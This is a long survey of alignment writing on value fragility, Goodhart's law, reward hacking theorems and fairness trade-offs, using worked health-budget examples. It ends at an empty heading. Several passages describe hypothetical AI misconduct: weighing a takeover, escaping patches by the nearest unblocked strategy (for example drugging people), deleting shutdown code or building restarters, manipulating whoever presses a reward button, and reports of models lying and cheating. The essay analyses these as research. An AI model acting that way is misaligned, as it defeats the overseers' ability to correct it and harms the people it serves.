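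In Yudkowsky's best-known example, an AI has every human value except boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience a mind can have and fills the galaxies with minds that have only this experience, forever. Nobody in this future is unhappy, but most people would think it a terrible waste. He has similar worries about other missing values. An AI that doesn't value contact with reality might put everyone in a convincing simulation, and one that doesn't value consciousness might build a busy civilisation in which nobody experiences anything.

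Some readers have objected that any capable AI would develop boredom on its own, since it couldn't do science or build spaceships without trying new things. The usual answer is that such an AI would explore only while exploring was useful. Once it had found the best option it was likely to find, it would repeat that option, whereas people go on wanting novelty for its own sake.

Yudkowsky says that there is more than one value whose loss would ruin everything, but he explicitly says that not every loss would, so his claim is narrower than people often think. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of his essays, ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important of these values. He adds that people might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these few things. This suggests that a good future needs a few essential values, which would be much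 easier to achieve than an exact copy of human morality.

Arbital makes a stronger claim. Suppose a complete description of worthwhile happiness takes up 1,000 bytes. An AI that has 950 of them might create none of the value rather than 95%, for example if the missing 50 bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious. These numbers are only illustrative, and the example removes the most important 50 bytes. If the missing bytes had been about having a good reputation, the loss might have been small.

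### Weights, omissions and who counts

How much harm an error does depends on the kind of error. With a wrong weight, the harm can grow smoothly as the error grows. In the health budget with logarithmic returns, lowering the South's weight from a half to a tenth lowers its share of the money from a third to an eleventh. Southerners are then badly off, but a slightly lower weight never suddenly leaves them with nothing, as it can when returns are constant.

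How much is lost when one value is missing depends on how values combine. Suppose a life has ten good features, and each scores 10 out of 10. If the life's value is the sum of the scores, losing one feature removes a tenth of the total, but if it's the product, losing one removes everything. Consciousness seems to multiply the value of other features, because pleasure that nobody feels is worth nothing, while reputation seems to add to it. Yudkowsky's most convincing examples are features that multiply, so they don't show that losing a typical item on Frankena's list would remove all value. An AI whose objective omits a feature also won't necessarily reduce that feature to zero, although some theorems give conditions under which it would.

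An objective can also have the wrong scope, which means it applies the right values to the wrong set of beings. Suppose the ministry's AI has an objective that covers every aspect of health and weighs all patients equally, but counts only registered citizens as patients. It will look after citizens very well and spend nothing on refugees, except where treating them protects citizens. Logarithmic returns don't help the refugees, because even the first pound spent on their health adds nothing to the AI's objective.

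An AI could also count too many things as people. In one of Arbital's examples, programmers ask an AI for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. If the AI really counted these programs as people, it could conclude that satisfying them takes far fewer resources than satisfying humans, and use our resources to run more of them. Mistakes about who counts as a person can therefore lead to an unjust society if the AI leaves out some humans, and might lead it to replace humanity altogether if it includes too many other things.

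### How hard the AI pushes

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind the examples. The closest he finds is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it.

The argument starts from two objectives that agree fairly well across familiar options. In ordinary hospitals, for instance, closing more files usually goes with curing more people. A superintelligence searches a far larger space of options, including many that no hospital would consider, and the two objectives may stop agreeing there. If they do, an option's top score on the wrong objective is no evidence of its score on the right one, and the expected result is about as worthless as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that an AI's values have to be exactly right, because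 someone still has to explain when and why the objectives stop agreeing.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay showed that whether a mistaken objective kills the mother depends on how strongly the Outcome Pump optimises for it. People leave burning buildings with a rescuer far more often than they are thrown out by an explosion, so the pump will produce an explosion only if its instructions favour one very strongly. Suppose a rescue starts out 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. If the pump favours the explosion by 99 to 1, a rescue is still about a hundred times as likely, but if it favours the explosion by a billion to one, the mother is almost certain to die.

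In a later essay, Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to conflate. One is value fragility. Another is that people or AIs who start out with similar values will end up with different ones after thinking them through. Either could be true without the other. A third is that future AIs will pursue whatever values they have to the extreme. He considers this an open question, because an AI might care about rules as well as outcomes, or get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the universe's resources.

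He also worries that the standard paperclip example biases people towards believing in fragility, since paperclips are very different from what humans want, not slightly different. An AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest might end up with slightly odd ideas of helpfulness and honesty. It's much less clear how hard the AI would have to pursue those ideas before the results became terrible.

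Many people feel that flaws in an AI's values matter less if no single AI is in charge. Carlsmith shares some of that intuition but hasn't found a strong argument for it. If several AIs divided up the universe and each optimised its own part, the result might be a mixture of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which is no better than paperclips alone. Sharing power clearly helps people who hold some of it, but it helps everyone else only if the AIs restrain one another in some useful way, and nobody has explained in detail how that would work.

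Fragility could also make an AI more likely to attempt a takeover. If its values differ slightly from ours, it may find our ideal future as worthless as we would find its own, so it may gamble on seizing power even when it would probably fail. Carlsmith suggests reducing this incentive by credibly promising AIs an acceptable outcome under human rule. But where takeover is very easy, an AI might attempt it even without fragility. If it would get 99% of what it wanted under human rule, it might still take over for the last 1%.

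### Would human values pass the same test?

The argument from extreme optimisation applies to humans as well as machines, and Carlsmith asks how many people's values would also lead to a worthless future. Some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or with wonderful lives in a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of worthless futures. If they still held these views after careful thought, they would be paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

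People who agree about nearly everything today can want very different things in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about most ordinary charities with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with the San Francisco area's trains, whose lines share a route through the middle of the network but end in different cities.

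Yudkowsky expects an AI's values to drift as it thinks about them, because nothing corrects a bad value the way "reality hits back" against a false belief when its predictions fail. Carlsmith points out that this is true of humans too. Humans share bodies, genes and upbringing, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to keep their values from drifting.

He thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips if they had total power, and he doesn't conclude that we should treat each other as paperclip maximisers. If different people's values are close enough for one person's rule to be that much better, an AI's values don't need to match ours exactly, and we need to know how close they have to be. If people's values aren't that close, an AI that perfectly served one faction would be almost as bad for everyone else as an indifferent one, and there would be little reason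 to treat factional rule as the milder failure.

### Time to notice and correct

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace doubts that even a slight gap between our description of a good future and a truly good one would lose everything. She also points out that an AI might not take over abruptly. If it instead became a large part of how the world runs, people could keep modifying it and building new AIs, and the outcome would depend on whether they could correct its errors faster than its influence grew.

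One reviewer of her post thought the two sides were talking past each other. Fragility measures how sensitive an outcome is to a change in values, and that depends on the circumstances. The same flawed objective might be fatal in an AI that takes over the world next week, but harmless in one that hundreds of institutions can overrule. A commenter added that nobody has defined "slightly wrong". A neural network may represent two descriptions very differently even if they look almost identical to a person.

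The economist Robin Hanson criticised this whole pattern of argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), published on the same day as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He summarises them as saying that training doesn't reveal what a mind will want later, so future AIs will want strange things and will kill us to get them. Hanson thinks this reasoning would apply equally to our own descendants, who will also change in ways we can't predict and will eventually be more powerful than any of us who are left. Few people would conclude that we have to prevent our descendants from existing. Hanson responds to the objection that AIs will change faster by saying that human culture also changes quickly and that clock time may not be the right measure.

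A commenter answered that most ways of banging iron together don't produce a working engine, but skilled engineers can still improve one, while random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. This is a good answer to the charge of proving too much, since parents and teachers try to pass on what they value. But AI companies also try to pass on values, and the analogy doesn't settle whether their training is more like engineering or more like random changes. Hanson also suggests that people might have a long time to react to how AIs behave and reward what they like. His case is much weaker if that time is short.

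### Do language models already know what people value?

Matthew Barnett argued in October 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that language models had weakened the case that value is fragile. For example, a language model asked how to rescue someone's mother from a building doesn't propose blowing it up. If a model can judge outcomes roughly as a sensible person would, specifying what people want looks far easier than earlier writers had suggested.

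Yudkowsky replies that he never said a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, he writes that the essay is about how much has to go into an AI's goals, which are separate from what it can predict. For example, a con artist can understand exactly what a victim cares about without caring about it too.

He is right about his own essay, which isn't about an AI, but other people's versions were less careful. *Value is complex and fragile*, an explainer from 2012, warned that a mind which hadn't evolved with us "wouldn't know what not to do". Language models are evidence against that. They also weaken part of Arbital's case, which is that defining worthwhile happiness by hand would be at least as hard as writing a rule that recognises pictures of cats. Programs learned to recognise cats from examples without anyone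 writing such a rule.

One could then try to use a model's good judgement as another AI's objective. According to a reply in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, nobody can simply plug a function into an AI, because approval has to come from something physical, such as a person pressing a button. A capable AI might discover that it could drug the person or build a robot to press the button. Barnett's argument therefore makes it more plausible that we could specify a good objective, but doesn't show that we could get an AI to adopt it.

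Quintin Pope is more optimistic about that second step. Yudkowsky often compares training to evolution, which selected people for eating nutritious food but produced people who love ice cream. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope answers that people love ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding. He concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He adds that training doesn't actively work against its designers.

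Pope admits that avoiding bad rewards isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose details they don't know. A critic replied that an AI may not be able to learn from examples alone which of two objectives its trainers meant if both fit the examples equally well. Pope's account still makes it more plausible that an AI would value something close to what its trainers rewarded. Whether that's close enough depends on whether the difference involves something like consciousness or something like reputation.

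Steven Byrnes thinks the optimists are broadly right about the models they have seen but wrong to expect the same of future ones. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that when language models gain abilities by imitating people, they also pick up human-like habits and desires. To illustrate how much of their ability comes from imitation, he guesses at a model's chance of producing a difficult proof. The chance might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after the model has learned to predict text, 1% after people have rated its answers, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On these invented numbers, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases.

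Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, so Byrnes expects an AI trained purely by reward to see people as useful facts about the world. He gives the example of a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts who sees Ahmed learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but feels no urge to fit in with the queue or to care how Ahmed feels. Byrnes also rejects the idea that an agent which benefits from cooperating 95% of the time would cooperate out of habit the other 5%, when cooperating doesn't benefit it.

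He thinks that training on human ratings makes models more pleasant without making them more trustworthy, because raters can't distinguish sincere kindness from kindness that hides a plan. Training for success on difficult tasks then favours kindness that hides a plan. His evidence that this had already begun is suggestive at best, since it was mostly reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than older ones. He also admitted that some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks that companies could fix. Researchers can partly check his prediction by measuring the values that models express as training on difficult tasks increases.

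Byrnes expects a more brain-like kind of AI to arrive eventually, one that doesn't learn by imitation. But he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and they disagree about, among other things, how close an AI's values must be to human values for the outcome to be good. His argument doesn't rely on small errors in values being disastrous, because it concerns an AI that gives no weight to people, whose values are far from human ones.

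### When almost right is worse than completely wrong

Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that getting an AI's values almost right could produce something worse than a future without value. A paperclip maximiser may not create many minds that can suffer, because its goal doesn't involve minds. An AI that has learned to value minds, but in a slightly wrong way, might create enormous numbers of them.

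His simplest example is an AI with a perfect representation of human values and one error, a stray minus sign that makes it minimise what it should maximise. The better its programmers described what people care about, the more thoroughly it would do the opposite. He compares this to an email in Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An aide asked whether a suspicious message was real, and a colleague who meant to type "illegitimate" typed "legitimate" instead. Gibberish would have done no harm, but this reply helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account.

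A less extreme case is an AI that fills the universe with minds it believes are happy. If its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, those minds might have depression or another severe mental illness. Suffering would be far less dense than in the minus sign case, because the AI wouldn't be trying to cause it, but the total could still be vast.

Tomasik concludes that improving an AI's values could make the future worse before making it better. The risk of a near miss would be very small with no alignment research and zero with perfect research, so it must peak somewhere in between. He gives a rough calculation for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, preventing all of it gains only that millionth, while an AI that accidentally pursued the reverse of its goal would bring about nearly all the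 rest. Giving an AI a goal of reducing suffering would then do more harm than good on average if the chance of such a reversal were above about one in a million.

That calculation depends on a toy example that Tomasik hopes is unrealistic, and developers could guard against a flipped sign with independent checks. He doesn't claim that near misses are worse overall. A paperclip maximiser might run simulations full of suffering because they were useful to it, while an AI with nearly human values might avoid the worst kinds of agony. His examples still show that closeness to human values isn't a reliable measure of safety, since the AI with the minus sign needs only one correction, while the paperclip maximiser needs a whole new objective.

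### Options nobody has thought about

Even values with no obvious error might not determine what to do in situations their holders never imagined. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026) by supposing that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. He writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants, and each arrangement goes wrong or leaves something important undone.

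One group of humans builds bridges for the ants and kills anteaters with spears. They do exactly what ants would ask for, but they never develop medicine, and an infectious disease wipes out colonies. Another group has more freedom and wants to kill anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to ant colonies for the satisfaction of spearing them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

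Restricting the humans makes them safer but less useful. If they may only give the ants information, they can point to food but can't explain a fungus. If they may only do things ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away but can't make an antifungal drug. In another memoir, the humans treat the anthill as sacred but may change anything else. They fill other planets with laboratories for protecting the ants, who can never leave Earth because moving them would alter the anthill.

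The last group tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. A council decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a right answer, because an ant that understood the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

The comparison assumes that an AI would be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, but a superintelligence might be much closer to us. If the AI is only somewhat better than the best scientists, the ministers can discuss their values with it and learn about options they hadn't thought of. Conitzer acknowledges that many alignment researchers may have a more modest system in mind, and he considers whether people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning with enough time and help. He isn't convinced, partly because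 people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery.

Some cases would be difficult even if the gap were smaller. Suppose the health ministry's AI offers to cure every disease by replacing patients' bodies with computer simulations of their brains. Ministers who have always wanted patients to live long and healthy lives may not know whether the simulated patients would be the same people, or people at all. They could count Northerners and Southerners equally and still not know whether the AI was about to save both populations or kill them.

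## Mathematical models of wrong objectives and of patches

Ministers who can't tell whether an AI's plan would save people or kill them might still hope to limit the damage by getting the AI's objective nearly right and adding a rule wherever it goes wrong. Simple mathematics shows when this would work.

### Two groups and one unit of resources

This example reduces the health budget to one unit of resources, split between two equally large groups, A and B, whose shares are a and b. It assumes that true welfare is ln a + ln b, using the same logarithmic curve as before. A group with nothing has a welfare of minus infinity, which stands here for death. An equal split is best and gives a total welfare of about −1.39. The numbers are only illustrative.

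An AI that maximises 0.8 ln a + 0.2 ln b gives B a fifth of the resources, and welfare falls to −1.83. Destroying a fifth of the resources and splitting the rest equally would reduce welfare to the same level. The unequal split is unfair, but everyone survives. An AI whose objective leaves people out spends all the resources on something else, and both groups die.

In these two cases, missing values are fatal and wrong weights do only mild harm, but the second result depends on the objective being curved. If the objective is linear, a slight bias is enough to leave one group with nothing, as in the health budget. For example, an AI that maximises 0.51a + 0.49b gives everything to A, so B dies.

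Other objectives lie between the curve and the straight line. If the AI maximises 0.51aᵖ + 0.49bᵖ, with p between 0 and 1, it sets a/b to (0.51/0.49) raised to the power 1/(1 − p). With the same bias, B gets 40% of the resources when p is 0.9 but only 1.8% when p is 0.99, so the outcome depends on the shape of the objective as well as the size of the error.

### What a rule changes

Now add a rule that B must get at least 0.1.

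| What the AI maximises | Split without the rule (a, b) | Welfare | Split with the rule (a, b) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln a + ln b | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.39 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.39 |
| 0.8 ln a + 0.2 ln b | 0.8, 0.2 | −1.83 | 0.8, 0.2 | −1.83 |
| 0.51a + 0.49b | 1, 0 | −∞ | 0.9, 0.1 | −2.41 |
| Something other than people | 0, 0 | −∞ | 0, 0.1 | −∞ |

The rule saves B from the AI with the straight-line objective, but B gets only 0.1, because that AI still prefers to give the rest to A. If B needs both food and medicine and the rule covers only food, the AI gives B 0.1 units of food and no medicine. In the last row, the rule keeps B alive but A dies, because nobody expected A to need protection.

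Yudkowsky calls this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy". If programmers penalise an AI's preferred option, it may next choose the most similar option that escapes the penalty. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* imagines an AI that wants to make people happy and begins by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine, and when they penalise every known drug, it plans to invent a new one. They then forbid it to drug anyone by force. It considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign for heroin. After one more penalty, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce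 their own opiates.

The argument applies only if the AI searches for whatever best meets some criterion, there are too many options for anyone to list, and the programmers can't define exactly what they value. Someone who bans the centre square in noughts and crosses can check all the other squares for a loophole. Nobody can list every chess position, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need an endless series of patches.

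A commenter on the entry objected that "maximise this, but not by these bad methods" is so obviously doomed that sensible people won't build it. The objection is fair for hand-written objectives, which today's language models don't have. But developers do train out particular bad behaviours when they find them, and only experiments can show whether this fails in a similar way.

A difficulty is "patch-resistant" if most simple fixes only move it elsewhere, though Arbital's *Patch resistance* stresses that it may still have a solution. Some difficulties are patch-resistant because the unwanted behaviour is useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI deletes its shutdown code because it can achieve more while running. If programmers penalise the deletion, it writes a function that restarts it after each shutdown. If they penalise that too, it builds another system to carry on its work while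 it is off. Other difficulties resist patches because what people want is too complicated for a short description, which is also the starting premise of the argument for value fragility.

The Arbital entry's historical comparison is more encouraging than its examples. Early AI researchers wanted programs to reason that a ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. They first tried rules of logic, which needed more and more special cases. Researchers then found causal models, which handle such reasoning compactly. The entry expresses doubt that human values have a similarly compact structure, but if they do, somebody might find it.

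Patches have also failed this way in practice. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame and found a powerful use for a rule that let damaged warships swap places with fuel ships in the rear. The organisers weakened the rule for the 1982 tournament. Lenat wrote that their changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

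Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that an AI should learn from its patches instead of merely obeying them. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one, and the owner adds a ban each time. A better robot would infer what the bans have in common and stop breaking vases. Armstrong hopes that an AI with enough examples could work out bans nobody had written, such as one on imprisoning small children.

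One reader thought that a learning system would do this naturally, because "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that the simplest explanation can also be dangerous. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is simpler than any account of what the people want. Armstrong worried that the AI might learn to manipulate whoever writes the patches. In the two-group example, his method would succeed if the AI inferred from the rule about B's food that B's survival matters, but fail if it inferred only that inspectors count food.

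### Goodhart's law and omitted values

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart described how proxies fail. The usual wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audits of British universities. This wording doesn't specify when a measure fails or how much harm follows, so several researchers have tried to prove more exact results.

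*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose objective includes some of the things a person values but not all of them. More of each thing is always better for the person, but limited resources force trade-offs. If the robot settles on a final state, everything its objective omits will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could slightly reduce something omitted, use the freed resources to increase something its objective includes, and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

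This result doesn't prove disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The main theorem gives the exact condition under which the robot eventually pushes the person's welfare below any level you name, provided the omitted things can fall far enough. The condition is roughly that moving the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns and rising costs typically satisfy it. In one example, a website's total value depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community wellbeing, but its ranking program maximises only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two of the four the program maximises.

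Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is a robot that leaves unchanged everything its objective omits, so any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. However, somebody has to make the robot avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of things.

The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. Suppose the biased AI has given A 0.8 and B 0.2. A little more is now worth four times as much to B as to A, so ministers tell the AI to increase b, and welfare rises until the shares are equal. If they don't change the objective again at that point, the AI keeps taking from A. Welfare is back where it started when b reaches 0.8, and A dies as b approaches 1. The guarantee therefore holds only if the AI doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. The last condition fails if the five-step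 argument for extinction is right. With both remedies and some further assumptions about the shapes of the curves, the process reaches the best possible outcome.

### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

A proxy could also give the wrong weights to things it does mention. Skalse, Howe and colleagues cover both kinds of error in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy "hackable" if there are two ways of behaving that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders.

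A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, this proxy reward can't be hacked, because it never reverses the true order of two outcomes. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much. Wrong weights can also make hacking possible. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts each room equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is unsafe, because it scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

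This robot has only a few choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction, for example by changing how often it does each thing, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all behaviour exactly as the true objective does and one that rewards all behaviour equally, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. Restricting the agent to behaviour that scores well on the proxy doesn't help.

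Each way an agent can behave corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. A reward function gives a direction in which reward increases. If the true objective and the proxy have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises reward under one and lowers it under the other. An agent that can move in every direction can make that change.

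This theorem may sound more alarming than it is, because the definition of hackability covers any disagreement between two objectives and doesn't measure how much anybody loses. The proxy with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is hackable because it ranks its own split above an equal one, but a proxy that leaves both groups with nothing is hackable too. The definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as a dishwashing robot whose proxy gives it no credit for solving climate change. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to produce hacking.

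An AI could make the same mistakes with a perfect objective if it predicted the world badly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when an AI can adjust its behaviour in every direction, any wrong model of the world will reverse the true ranking of some pair of plans, unless the errors never affect the ranking or either the true model or the AI's model makes every plan look equally good. The proof again compares directions of improvement, this time in the real world and in the AI's model. The paper also corrects a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that a useful, unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of behaviours, by adding the condition that the points representing those behaviours don't all lie on one line. Even with that condition, a finite set gives no similar guarantee against errors in the AI's model.

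The same paper calculates how far ahead an AI can safely plan if people will tolerate small mistakes. If each step earns between 0 and 1 points, the model's probabilities are off by at most 1%, and people accept any misranking worth up to one point, the AI can plan about 11 steps ahead. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends this to only about 101 steps. An AI with good values that allocates a health budget decades ahead could therefore still produce a bad plan because its predictions are slightly wrong, perhaps for whichever group it has less data about.

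### When rare errors dominate

Companies train many language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether this penalty limits the effect of these mistakes.

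The score is U = V + X, where V is an answer's true quality and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. Statisticians say that height has a light tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, and that wealth has a heavy tail, because some people are thousands of times as rich as average.

If errors in the score have a heavy tail, a language model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty and almost no improvement in quality. Suppose it produces answers scoring above a number t with probability c/t. These answers add at least about c to the average score, however large t is. The penalty is at most about (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is how often the original model would score above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. Apart from these very rare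 answers, whose scores are enormously wrong, the model behaves almost exactly as before.

If error and quality are independent and both have light tails, average quality can instead rise without limit as developers relax the penalty, despite the errors, provided quality itself has no upper limit. This is evidence against the idea that any imperfection in an objective must ruin the result. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two openly available reward models and searched for answers that scored unusually high. Their results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous and they couldn't search every possible answer.

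However, they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers. The highest-scoring answers are then mostly mediocre ones that the model overrated, so harder optimisation never produces excellent answers, even though the errors have light tails and average to zero.

The word "catastrophic" in their title means that optimisation leaves quality no better than the original model's, not that anyone dies. Active harm requires a further assumption, such as the competition for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if true value has a heavier tail than the error, but as the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines similar cases without assuming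 independence, and in its worst case the true goal falls to its minimum.

### From missing measurements to wrong weights

Newer papers often claim that the problem is built into evaluation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees who neglect work their managers can't measure. In their model, an AI partly shares its designers' aims and partly responds to whatever its evaluators reward. They prove that it always puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities, except those that deserve none. The evaluation gives extra weight only to measured qualities, so the AI gains by moving effort to them from unmeasured ones.

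In the two-group example, this shows how failing to measure a group's welfare can lead the AI to give that group too little weight. Suppose evaluators measure only A's welfare. If the AI's behaviour depends equally on the evaluation and on its designers' real aims, it weights A at 1 and B at ½, and B gets a third of the resources. If the evaluation accounts for 90% of its behaviour, B gets an eleventh. B gets nothing only if the AI has absorbed none of what its designers care about. So whether an omission leads to unfairness or death depends partly on how much concern for people the AI learned other than through the evaluation.

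Wang and Huang present their axioms as ones no alignment researcher could deny, but their argument also depends heavily on an assumption about how the AI weighs evaluation against its designers' aims. They also argue that evaluators will fall behind as AIs get more tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred tools in 4,950, so checking every interaction soon requires too many resources. This argument is less convincing if one good test of the final result can detect many bad interactions at once.

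An AI can also learn a wrong objective by watching people. Someone who accepts an unpleasant injection wants to be healthy, but an AI that observes the choice may conclude that the person values injections. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a small example in which even slight confusion of this kind is disastrous. The agent can wait without losing points, or it can pass through an unpleasant middle stage, where it loses one point, to collect a large reward before waiting again.

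Suppose the reward is 20 points and each wait lasts about a hundred steps. Going round the cycle properly earns roughly 0.2 points per step. An AI that mistakenly values the middle stage at +1 can stay there permanently and earn one point per step by its own count, while the person loses one point per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning from choices can produce this confusion when people choose with the future in mind. Their theorem that slight confusion can cause severe harm applies only to this three-stage example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the reward is hard to revisit and the means are easy to repeat.

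### Assumptions that real systems may not meet

Most of these theorems describe an agent that pursues a fixed objective as far as it can. Present systems usually don't fit this description, because they run for a limited time, people retrain them, and goal misgeneralisation can leave them with an objective that no theorem about the reward function describes. A superintelligence would probably resemble the agent in the theorems more closely, at least in how thoroughly it searched for options, so success with weaker systems is limited evidence that the theorems won't matter.

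Several assumptions serve mainly to make the proofs work. Skalse and colleagues consider only worlds with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people always want more of everything they value and that the robot's objective stays fixed unless somebody updates it.

The results also depend heavily on how failure is defined. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a system as hacking only if it does worse on the true objective than an existing baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that under this looser definition, a reward function repaired with human feedback can be safe to optimise. So the impossibility results don't show that correcting an objective is hopeless.

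But an unfair outcome can satisfy the looser definition. Suppose that before the AI arrived, B received only 0.05 of the resources, for a welfare of −3.05. An AI that gives B a fifth raises welfare to −1.83 and passes the test, even though it still gives A four times as much as B. A guarantee of doing no worse than the present is valuable to somebody worried about extinction, but it does little for people who object to how resources are shared now.

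### Bias can resist patching too

So far, the rules have failed because an AI with a bad objective got around them. Some unfairness would remain even without a bad objective, because reasonable demands for fairness can contradict one another.

Suppose an AI estimates each patient's chance of needing an operation. Half of Southern patients need one, but only a fifth of Northern patients do. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), considers three requirements for fair scores. A score of 30% should mean that, in each region, 30% of patients with that score need the operation. The average score of patients who need it should be the same in both regions, and so should the average score of patients who don't. The paper proves that no scoring system can meet all three requirements unless it predicts perfectly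 or the two regions have equal rates of need.

To prove this, let p be the share of a region's patients who need the operation, y their average score and x the average score of everyone else. If the scores are accurate, the overall average is p, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Rearranging gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both regions, p must be too, unless every prediction is perfect. For instance, if patients who need the operation average 70% in both regions, those who don't need it average 30% in the South and 7.5% in the North. An auditor can force the averages for patients who don't need it to match, but only by making the scores inaccurate or creating a gap between the regions among patients who do.

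This resembles patch resistance because removing one unfair gap opens another, but the cause is arithmetic, not a system searching for loopholes. Even an AI that valued everyone equally would face the same conflict. The harm is limited, though, because better predictions shrink the conflict and perfect predictions remove it, so a superintelligence might come close to removing it.

Better prediction wouldn't fully settle what is fair. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that whether a procedure is fair depends on what people assume about the gap between recorded data and the qualities they care about. Suppose hospitals have spent less on Southern patients. If spending reflects illness, the AI should treat similar records alike. If Southerners were equally ill but couldn't reach a doctor, similar records hide different needs, and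 the AI should correct for region. That correction can be unfair if spending does reflect illness.

Training on human feedback may involve a further conflict over whose values count. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025), a position paper, claims that no such method can be practical to compute, robust, and fully representative of people's different values all at once. It argues that developers now give up representing everyone to get practicality and some robustness. If that's right, a company could fix every bug in its training and still have to decide whose values its AI will represent badly.

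## How unfair social orders could become permanent or fatal

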